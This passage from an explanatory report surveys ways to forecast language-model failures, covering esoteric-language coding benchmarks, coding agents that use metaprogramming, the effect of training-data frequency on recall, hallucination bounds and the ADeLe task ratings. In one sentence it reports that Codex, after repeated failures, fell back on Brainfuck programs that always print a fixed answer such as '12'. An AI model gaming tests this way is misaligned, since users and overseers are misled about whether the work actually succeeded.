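Among the five languages, the one with more repositories has the higher best score in five of the ten possible pairs, which is no better than chance. If scarce data explained the scores, it should have the higher score in most pairs. Befunge-98 beats Brainfuck with less than a twentieth of the repositories, and Shakespeare beats Whitespace with less than a tenth. Some of the gaps are tiny (Shakespeare leads Unlambda by a single problem), but the repository counts range from 11 to 2,028, and a useful predictor should do better than chance over a range that wide.

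The top models get perfect scores in Python and JavaScript, which each have more than 600,000 repositories, while scores are 11% or less in every language with about 2,000 or fewer. The benchmark includes no languages with counts in between, so it can't show how many repositories a language needs before a model becomes reliable in it.

Each language's built-in features may explain the order better. Befunge-98 has a command that reads an entire integer. Brainfuck reads one character at a time, so a program that adds 5 and 7 has to convert both characters to numbers, add them, and convert the result back into the characters "1" and "2". It also has to handle minus signs and totals above 255, the largest value one cell can hold. The earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could run its programs and try again. Codex reversed a string in Brainfuck on its first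 attempt but couldn't add two integers after ten attempts.

The paper attributes these failures to scarcity within the language, estimating that fewer than 0.1% of Brainfuck programs online contain the code needed to handle decimal numbers. That may be right, in which case a count of all Brainfuck programs would not reveal the gap, as with the nearly finished boards in the 15 puzzle. But handling decimal numbers also takes more work in Brainfuck, so a forecaster could have predicted the same failures from the list of commands, without the 0.1% estimate.

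### Are the languages just hard?

The main objection to reading the benchmark as a test of familiarity is that people designed these languages to be difficult, so a model might do badly in them however many examples it had seen. The main text of *EsoLang-Bench* partly supports this objection. It attributes the benchmark's difficulty to scarce data and deliberately exotic syntax, and calls the syntax more important.

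Appendix Q gives four kinds of evidence against the objection. AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They have made new discoveries in mathematics and algorithms. They remain accurate in less common but practical languages, such as Rust. And when only the depth of a task increases, accuracy tends to fall gradually. In one study of mathematical functions built up in layers, a score combining precision and recall fell from about 1.0 at two layers to about 0.2 at a hundred. According to the appendix, difficulty alone doesn't push a model's score close to zero across a whole benchmark, so the absence of training examples must matter too.

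The first two points are weak, because a model that can prove theorems may still be bad at tracking a pointer through thousands of plus and minus signs. Rust is a better comparison, but it was designed for practical use, so it differs from Brainfuck in difficulty as well as frequency. According to the appendix, a causal claim would still need a controlled experiment with an invented language, in which researchers hold syntactic complexity fixed and vary how much of the language the model sees in training. Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment by inserting new tasks into training text at chosen frequencies, but they used small models and did not test programming languages.

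The benchmark also lacks a human comparison. The author who wrote the solutions could test them as he went, and the paper makes no claim about how an ordinary programmer would do. Adding two integers is an easy task, but nobody has measured whether people who know Brainfuck find it easy in that language. The benchmark shows that success in Python doesn't carry over to these languages, but it is weaker evidence that the models are failing at something simple.

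### Agents that write programs to write programs

Three months later, the results were very different. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to six coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in one session, with files it could keep and reuse, unlimited test runs, and up to three graded submissions per problem.

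| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

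Whitespace had been the only language that no model could use, but it became the best or joint best language for every agent. Brainfuck, by far the most common of the four languages, was the worst or joint worst for five of the six agents, so repository counts would again have predicted performance poorly.

The two strongest agents often used metaprogramming, writing a Python program to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing that code by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 started out writing Brainfuck by hand and solved the first three problems, which involved printing or echoing text. Its handwritten program for adding two integers was 1,884 characters long and failed. It then wrote a Python library that tracked what each memory cell held, and used it to generate a 24,500-character program, which passed. It kept using the library for later problems.

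To test how much this mattered, Sharma and colleagues required the two agents to write Brainfuck directly. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Part of the drop may have come from losing the command line, which the researchers removed to enforce the rule but which the agents had also used for testing. The generator's language made little difference. With JavaScript instead of Python, the agents solved 63 and 77 problems, and with Rust they solved 55 and 79. So the agents did well in Brainfuck largely by writing programs in a familiar language to generate it.

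The evidence on Whitespace is inconsistent. The paper's appendix describes the strongest agents building a generator before the first problem, but the project page of Sharma and colleagues describes them solving the Whitespace problems without one.

Weaker agents didn't benefit from being told about the technique. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based on what the strongest agents had done, and then gave them the advice together with a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions. These are the Brainfuck problems they solved, out of 80:

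| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

A folder of helper code raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 15% to 80% without any change to the model, its training data or the problems. A forecast based only on the model and the language would have missed the improvement.

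### How much of the difference comes from tools

It is tempting to credit the tools with the whole rise from 11% to nearly 100%, but the two studies differ in several ways.

| | EsoLang-Bench | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between problems | Nothing | The agent's files |
| Running code | Never, or after each attempt, depending on the method | Without limit |
| Feedback from graded tests | None, or each input with its expected and actual output | The number of tests passed |
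| Graded attempts | One, or one plus up to five revisions | Up to three |
| Who writes out the program | The model | The model, or a program it has written |

The last row matters because a bare model has to write all 24,500 characters of a program itself, and one mistake can ruin it. An agent can write a much shorter Python script that generates the repetitive code.

Access to an interpreter wasn't enough by itself. The earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* also tested two agents that could run their code, Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, and they averaged about 11% across Brainfuck and Befunge-98. By the June study, the models had improved and the protocol had become more generous, and no experiment separates the two effects. Within the June study, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 4 with the same workspace. Tools seem to help a strong model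 much more than a weak one, which gains little.

GPT-5.4's failure rate on Brainfuck problems varied widely with its set-up. The bare model with test feedback failed 94% of the problems, if the score really is GPT-5.4's. As an agent that had to write the code directly, it failed 64%, and with its full workspace it failed 1%. A failure forecast therefore has to name the tools as well as the model, because a warning that "GPT-5.4 is unreliable in Brainfuck" would be wrong about the agent with the full workspace, even though it fits the bare model.

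Scores on ordinary programming would not have given these forecasts either. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, the six agents' models all scored between 73% and 80%. The agent with the higher SWE-Bench score did better in the rare languages in 10 of the 15 possible pairs. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, rank 13 of the 15 pairs correctly. That counts against the strict form of Mitchell's claim that skill doesn't predict performance on similar tasks. It also suggests that a forecaster should pick a benchmark that resembles the way the system will work, even if the subject is different. With six agents, though, a couple of reversals would change these numbers a lot.

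### Running the code as a warning

Running a program can reveal a failure, but how much it helps to fix one depends on the model. In *EsoLang-Bench*, showing GPT-5.4 the results of its tests raised its Befunge-98 score from 2.5% to 11%, but no amount of feedback produced a working Whitespace program. Adding a second model to comment on the errors gave no further improvement. When Sharma and colleagues varied the number of test runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only on Befunge-98, and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly improved.

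Running a program gives the best warning of failure in the languages least familiar to the model. If the interpreter rejects a program, the user knows it has failed even if she can't read it. A single run would have exposed most of the Unlambda failures this way, but most of the failed Brainfuck programs ran and printed something. To catch those, someone has to know what the output should be. An agent can write its own test cases, but Sharma and colleagues note that these often missed the unusual inputs in the hidden tests. For example, a program that adds 5 and 7 correctly may still fail on −3 and 10.

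The number of attempts is another clue, and it is available before the agent finishes. In the earlier Codex test, the agent made one to three attempts on the Brainfuck problems it solved and ten on those it failed. In its later attempts at adding two integers, Codex resorted to programs that always printed the same thing, such as "12". However, an agent can still succeed after many attempts. When Sharma and colleagues allowed Claude Opus 4.6 up to 30 test runs per problem, it solved many Brainfuck problems within three runs but needed 19 for one. An assistant could reasonably raise its estimate of the chance of failure after several unsuccessful runs, as long as past results show by how much.

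### Newer models and languages in commercial use

The newest models in either study are GPT-5.4 and the Claude 4.6 family, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The top agent scores are already near the maximum, so repeating the June test with GPT-6.2 Astra would reveal little about where it fails, but the bare-model test could still be informative. *EsoLang-Bench* set out a plan to retest models every six months from 1 November 2026, each time with at least 40 new problems that stay private.

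Few people need a Brainfuck program, but many companies have their own small languages, configuration formats and programming interfaces that rarely appear in public code. Sharma and colleagues intend the esoteric languages as a stand-in for these. They also cite two 2025 evaluations by the software company Convex in which models broke platform-specific rules.

The stand-in could mislead in either direction. A company's language is usually designed for people to use, so a model may do better with it than with Brainfuck, even if the two are equally rare. But every agent in the June study had a complete language reference, a working interpreter and problems with exact answers. An employee who asks for a change to an in-house billing format may have an outdated manual and no safe way to run the result. The bare-model scores may then be the better guide, even if the model runs as an agent.

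## Forecasts from how often a domain appears in training data

Repository counts failed to rank the five obscure programming languages, but they are only a crude measure of how much of a model's training data concerns a particular task. For questions of fact, researchers can use a more direct measure by counting the training documents likely to contain the answer.

### Counting the documents behind a question

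Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question, using models whose training text is public. A program called an entity linker recorded which people, places and things each document mentioned, treating "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" as the same person. The researchers ran the same program on each question and its answer, and picked one entity from each. If the question mentioned several, they chose the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the corpus count is the number of training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, the answer.

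They then group the questions by count (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on) and calculate the model's accuracy in each group. A forecaster can fit a line to these averages, plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the count, and use it to estimate the model's accuracy on a new question.

A document that mentions both Dante and Florence may not say where he was born. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents had enough information to answer the question, another 27% had some relevant information, and the other 40% had none.

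Counting the documents that mention one entity in a question, such as Dante or Florence, predicts accuracy less well than counting the documents that mention both. Accuracy does rise with the single-entity count across all the questions, but the relationship disappears among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. A forecaster who knows only that a subject is famous therefore can't tell which facts about it are rare.

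### What a tenfold rise in the count buys

BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, got about 25% of trivia questions right when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. That is roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold rise. An invented curve with the same slope is:

accuracy = 20% + 10% × log₁₀(count)

| Relevant documents | Accuracy | Forecast probability of error |
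|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 100 | 40% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 40% |

The first 10-point gain in the table takes 90 more documents, the next takes 900, and the third takes 9,000. Doubling the count adds only 3 points wherever it starts, so a rough count is enough for a forecast. The line would reach 100% at a hundred million documents and can't keep rising after that, so researchers often fit an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends instead.

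Even a regular curve can give weak forecasts for individual questions. Suppose each row of the table has 100 questions. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC is only about 0.63, because every group contains many successes and failures that can't be distinguished by the count. A chart of the four averages would show a straight line but not this weakness.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, got a similar figure from real questions. They used RedPajama, an open model family with public training data, and counted how often short sequences from each question appeared in 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of that data. On general-knowledge questions, the counts had an AUROC of about 0.6. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words did better.

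Adding counts to the model's probabilities helped a little. On one set of trivia questions, the best classifier using probabilities alone correctly identified whether an answer was right or wrong 77.6% of the time, and adding counts raised this to 78.1%. On a second set, accuracy rose from 64% to 73%, but results varied a lot from run to run. Zhang and colleagues counted strings of text, and counting linked entities might work better.

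### Testing whether scarcity is the cause

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered the same kind of question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, which is the opposite of the models' pattern. Models given a passage containing the answer showed the same pattern as people, so the rare questions were not confusing in themselves.

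The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the public collection of web text. They then deleted every document relevant to 100 questions from each document-count group and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had only a few.

This is good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy, at least for facts. It is weaker evidence about the slope of the curve, because the experiment removed all of a question's documents instead of, say, nine in ten. The deletions also removed about 30% of C4, so the second model had less training overall.

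### Rare numbers and rare pictures

Term counts also predicted performance on tasks that require more than recall. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on arithmetic. The model was over 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less common in its training data.

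With two worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 78 points higher on multiplication questions containing the most common tenth of numbers than on those containing the least common tenth. For addition, the gap was 17 points. For converting decades to years, the gap disappeared once the prompt had eight examples, evidently because the model had picked up the rule, which is just to add a zero to the end of the number.

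Razeghi and colleagues make no claim about cause. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 tend to be common and are easier to multiply, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times, so a model can apparently do worse on something that is only relatively rare.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found the same shape of curve for images. They tested 34 models that either match pictures to text or generate pictures, using 4,029 concepts. For each concept, they counted the training examples in which it appeared in both the picture and the caption. Performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in that count.

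Common concepts may also have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could explain the trend. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million most similar examples from a set of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy fell, but the trend remained. They then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The picture-matching models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, though the gap was smaller for the more capable models. All the models in these two studies are now old.

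### What newer models do with rare facts

Later experiments on open training data suggest a looser relationship. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks facts through training by recording which passages mention both the subject and the answer. It reports that during a 20,000-step stretch of training, models learned 8% of the facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times but forgot 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Its largest model was also more accurate when the passages referred to both the subject and the answer explicitly.

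A model may therefore answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. For this reason, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which trained several models on Wikipedia, measures how a model's chance of recalling a fact changes with the number of times it has seen that fact, rather than looking for a single moment when the model learns it.

For the strongest models, storage no longer seems to be the main obstacle, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to a name and asked it to supply the name. To test recall, they asked four questions about the fact, two in each direction (for example, which band first played at the Boardwalk club, and where Oasis first played). The model had to answer all four reliably.

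GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed the recall test on 25% to 33%. Rare facts were only a few points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

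A forecast for a rare fact should therefore depend on whether the model will reason first. The result may not extend to facts that appear only on an old forum or in a scanned report, because developers probably give Wikipedia more weight in training than most other text.

Training-data counts seem to matter much less when the user supplies the information. In *MemoReason* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Think answered questions about 100 documents, first with the real names and then with invented ones. If familiarity helped, accuracy should have dropped most where the real names were common in the training data. The correlation was −0.10, and its confidence interval included zero. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that counts for the question did not predict errors when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A low count is therefore a better reason to worry when the model must answer from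 memory than when the prompt includes the relevant text.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. For a calibrated base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, this minimum is close to the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once.

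The argument starts with an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose ten training sentences each give somebody's birthday. Six are about Einstein, two are about a mayor, and the other two are about people who each appear only once. Two of the ten are singletons, so the method estimates a 20% chance that the next such sentence will be about someone new. A model that imitates its training text faithfully should then produce birthdays for unfamiliar people about 20% of the time. It has to guess those dates, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. The share of singletons indicates roughly how much the model has not seen, but the model may well have memorised the birthdays in the singletons.

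Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model gives to the answers it rates above a certain threshold with how often those answers occur in the training distribution.

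With a billion training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point, so the model must be wrong at least 19% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90 and the minimum error rate falls below zero, so the bound is no use for forecasting. Small specialist collections are likely to have this problem.

The 2025 result depends on several assumptions:

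- The correct answers are random and independent of each other, so no pattern helps the model guess.
- Each question has one correct answer, written in one way.
- The training data contains no errors.
- Users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data does.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the last three assumptions fail. If the first fails, a model may do better than the bound. For example, someone can often work out the first few digits of an unfamiliar town's dialling code from its region.

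The earlier theorem does not model questions. It assumes that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, and that far more of them are false than true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a further assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen statements, the correction grows with the size of the corpus until the bound rules nothing out.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on very simple models trained on film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models overconfident about those facts and cut false statements by up to 40%, in larger language models as well as the simple ones. Poor calibration can therefore lower the error rate, as the δ in the formula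 implies.

The bound does not apply directly to commercial assistants because they have been through post-training, which can make a model less calibrated and teach it to decline questions. It also gives one number for a whole class of facts, so it can't show which birthday questions a model will get wrong.

Kalai and Vempala argue that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear many times in its training data, such as references to well-known papers, or to get arithmetic wrong. When models do make those mistakes, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity or poor recall.

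### Searching the training text

Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine to link entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. Anyone can now get a cruder count from infini-gram, a search tool that covers several public training corpora. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) gives the query time as about 30 milliseconds. Infini-gram uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All the copies of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program only has to find the first and the last. Each comparison halves what is left to search, so about 40 comparisons are enough to find either one in a trillion tokens.

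The tool's count is a minimum. It includes only exact matches, so it misses copies of a sentence that differ only by a curly quotation mark or the position of a line break. It also misses any copies in a final stage of pretraining on a separate mix of text, which the public index for OLMo 2, a family of open models, leaves out.

Long passages make poor queries because a 140-word paragraph typically returns zero matches even when its individual sentences return some. An offline index can also look like a count of zero, so a forecaster should first search for a phrase she knows is in the index.

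OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, takes an answer written by an OLMo model and highlights the long stretches that appear word for word in the training data, with links to the documents. Readers can then see whether a claim has a source. A claim with a match may still be false, since the document may be wrong or about something else. Zhang and colleagues found that even the most frequent answers were often false. GPT-4 made a similar error when it decoded ciphers, replacing rare words with common ones.

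### Stand-ins for closed models

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can search those companies' training data, so forecasters have to estimate a domain's frequency indirectly. One way is to count how often the domain appears in a public corpus and assume that the private one is similar. Some evidence supports this assumption. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by count in each of five public corpora, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Web text seems to contain much the same facts however people collect it. But the five corpora overlap in their sources, and a company may have bought or written material that appears in none of them.

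Another option is a public number that should rise and fall with the amount of text about a subject. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used the number of scholarly works listed in OpenAlex, a public index of research. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored the references from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the scores fitted this curve:

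score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the size of the model, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model that scores 0.50 on one topic would score 0.61 on a topic with ten times as many works, while a model ten times larger would score 0.81 on the original topic. Size and topic together account for 60% of the variation in scores, with topic contributing 18 of those 60 points. Only those 18 points can help a forecaster who already knows which model she is using.

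The largest open model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Yet the correlation between its scores and the number of works was only 0.02 across all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues suggest the correlation was low because the model did so well on most topics that there was little left to predict. For a strong model, the proxy may help predict failures on the very rarest topics but be of little use for ranking the others.

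The rural topic was also harder. Any real and relevant paper earned credit, but a model had to find almost a third of the 32 available. The study therefore can't separate the effect of how well a model remembers each paper from the effect of how many papers exist.

A paper's citation count is a proxy for how often it appears in training data. Smith and colleagues found that the real papers listed by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model, had a median of 2,419 citations. The median for the 405-billion-parameter version was 806, so the larger model could list papers that were less well known. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) split 100 generated references at the median citation count and found that the more-cited half was significantly more accurate.

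Calderon and colleagues recorded visits to Wikipedia pages. Page views are easy to look up, but they measure how many people read about a subject, which can differ from how much people have written about it. A minor actor in a new hit series may have a million readers but very little text written about them. Page views and citations also describe only one entity or paper, so they have the same weakness as counting documents about Dante without checking whether they mention Florence.

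### Languages with little online text

Of all rare domains, languages with little training data affect the most people. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on rare knowledge and divides that knowledge into four kinds: rare languages and dialects, cultures with little presence online, specialist subjects, and very recent or long-past events. It reports severe drops in performance in African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi. In languages with little training data, models also follow instructions less well and are more likely to produce unsafe content.

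Tokenisers can add to the problem of scarce text because developers usually design them around English. A tokeniser may split an Amharic word into a long string of fragments, which makes it harder for a model to learn from the few examples it has. Amharic and Sepedi also build words from many parts. Two languages with the same amount of text online could therefore have quite different error rates.

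A count for a whole language can also hide differences within it. Many people in India type their language in the Latin alphabet. The survey cites a study in which models did consistently worse on messages typed this way than on messages in the language's own script, even when they seemed to understand what the user wanted. In another study, models failed reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English but reliably solved the same problems in standard English, a contrast like the one between Brainfuck and Python.

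Suppose someone asks a model a question in Amharic. If the question is about a famous footballer, the answer probably appeared many times in the model's English training data, but the model may fail to retrieve or express it in Amharic. If the question is about the rules of a local court, the answer may be rare in every language. A forecast based only on the amount of Amharic text in the training data would be the same for both questions. Asking again in English can help separate the two cases, since a model that answers correctly only in English has learned the fact but can't retrieve or express it in Amharic.

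The curves above are little help for languages other than English. Kandpal and colleagues counted only English documents and did not study whether models could use facts they had read in other languages. Smith and colleagues used only English topics, and warn that both the height and the slope of their curve could be very different elsewhere. Forecasters need a recent test of the specific model in the language concerned, because developers can add training text in that language between releases.

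### Where counts mislead

A model can learn about a rare subject from text about related ones. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small models on their grasp of rare words. Half had trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. Accuracy fell steadily as words became rarer, but the models with the larger corpus did better on words that appeared equally often, such as ten times. The other 90 million words had presumably taught them enough about English to make better use of ten examples. The same count can therefore go with different accuracy in different corpora, and a rare language close to Spanish should be easier for a model than an equally rare one with no relatives that are common in the training data.

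Models can also combine common parts into something that never appears in the training data. Hardly anyone writes about 73 decades, but a model that can add a zero can convert them to years. A forecaster who searched for the exact request would find nothing and expect a failure. Counting only the parts can instead lead a forecaster to underestimate the risk of failure. Badhe and colleagues report that models make mistakes when a speaker switches between two languages in one sentence, even if they can handle both.

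Near-duplicates can make a count too low or too high. If a thousand websites carry the same press release with small changes, an exact search finds only some of the copies. But developers usually remove duplicates before training, so a count in the raw text could be a thousand when the model saw the release once. Miao and Kearns's experiment with repeated examples suggests that this difference matters.

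Synthetic data, which developers generate with programs or other models, is even harder to account for. A company could turn one manual for a rare file format into thousands of practice questions that no public search would find. Performance may still depend on how often a domain appears in training, with synthetic examples included in the count. Udandarao and colleagues saw the same trend in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions, but they could count the examples, and outsiders can't count a company's private ones.

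Post-training changes what a low count predicts. It can give a model practice at tasks that are rare in text. It can also teach the model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, as Badhe and colleagues describe, so the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one.

### Facts and procedures

The evidence that counts can forecast performance is strongest for factual recall. It includes an experiment that removed the relevant documents from the training data, similar trends across many models, and a theorem for the extreme case. It makes sense that counts should work best for facts, because a model that has never read a person's birthday cannot derive it.

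Procedures are different because one rule covers endless cases. Razeghi and colleagues' results on arithmetic are correlational and date from 2022. The best causal evidence, from Huang and colleagues, is from small models. Reasoning has also narrowed the performance gap between common and rare versions of a task, as o1's results on ciphers and sorting showed.

Kalai and colleagues make a similar distinction, attributing letter-counting errors to a poor model of the task rather than to missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 found two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" on each of ten attempts, but DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and found one. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data. If so, nobody could have predicted which model would answer correctly from how often the task appeared in that data.

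Many requests need both a fact and a procedure. Badhe and colleagues note that models can do well on standard bar exam questions and still invent local statutes and lower-court rules. A forecaster could assess the two parts of such a request separately. The legal reasoning is common in training data and probably safe, but the text of the local rule is rare, and a low count there is a good reason to check it.

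## Forecasts from ratings of what a task demands

A corpus count can measure how rare the text of a local court rule is, but not how much reasoning a question about that rule requires. A forecaster can estimate both by rating the request before the model answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a language model as the rater. Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study of errors on easy tasks. *Nature* published a revised version of the 2025 paper on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

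People's guesses are a weak alternative. In a 2024 forecasting challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, which Zhou and colleagues cite in the *Nature* supplement, people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance.

### Item response theory

The method borrows from item response theory, which specialists in psychological testing developed to compare people and questions on a single scale. A person's position on the scale is her ability, θ, and a question's position is its difficulty, b. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

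P(right) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The number a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer changes as the gap between ability and difficulty grows. With a = 1, someone with an ability of 3 has a chance of σ(1) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, on a question of difficulty 2. On a question of difficulty 5, the chance is σ(−2), or about 12%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is always 50%. Some versions add a minimum probability for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

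Statisticians estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, from a table showing who got which questions right. A new request therefore has no estimated difficulty until somebody has attempted it, which is a problem for forecasting in a rare domain, where almost every request is new. The estimates also depend on who took the test. Zhou and colleagues mention two studies, made a few months apart, in which one found three abilities underlying language models' scores and the other found only one, probably because they tested different models.

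An older variant, the linear logistic test model, calculates a question's difficulty from a list of what the question requires, even for questions that nobody has attempted. But it gives each test-taker only one ability score, so it can't describe a test-taker that is strong in some areas and weak in others.

### How ADeLe rates tasks and models

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (short for AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), keeps the idea of calculating difficulty from requirements but uses many abilities. They collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 tasks, and had GPT-4o rate each question on these scales:

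| Group | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention, comprehension, expression, abstraction, finding relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one does and doesn't know, understanding other minds, logic, quantities, space |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, formal sciences, applied sciences, everyday life |
| Extraneous features (3) | Atypicality (how uncommon the task is), volume (how long it takes), unguessability (how often a guess would be wrong) |

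The first 18 are demands, rated from 0 to 5, where 5 includes anything harder. Unguessability is rated from 0 to 100. A multiple-choice question with four options gets 75 because a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. GPT-4o's instructions describe each level of each demand and give three example questions per level. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantities.

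To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good.

Zhou and colleagues then measure a model's ability on each demand. They take the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating, plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand, and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right.

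Unlike an average score, this ability score barely depends on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of the natural-science questions right. Repeating each of the hardest ones 500 times would lower its average score to below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

### From ratings to a forecast

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task whose demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail, because its second ability is two levels below what the task demands.

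Applying σ to each gap between ability and demand gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, but combining these into a single probability is hard. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues tried several kinds of average. The ordinary average of these four numbers is 67% and the geometric mean is 52%. In both, the three easy demands offset most of the effect of the one the model can't meet. A request in a rare domain could easily have this pattern if it is simple except for needing one piece of knowledge the model lacks. The best of the averaging formulas had an AUROC of 0.76 across the 15 models tested.

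Their main forecaster is therefore an assessor trained on each model's record. It is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort questions by simple tests, such as whether the logic rating is above 3, and then vote. A tree can learn to predict failure from a single high demand. The assessor uses only a question's 19 ratings, not the ability scores. After GPT-4o had rated the questions and the model had answered them, training an assessor took four seconds on a laptop processor.

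Assessors predate ADeLe. In 2022, Zhou and others trained a small language model to predict when a larger one would fail, and it identified nearly half of the failures in advance.

### Results for 15 models

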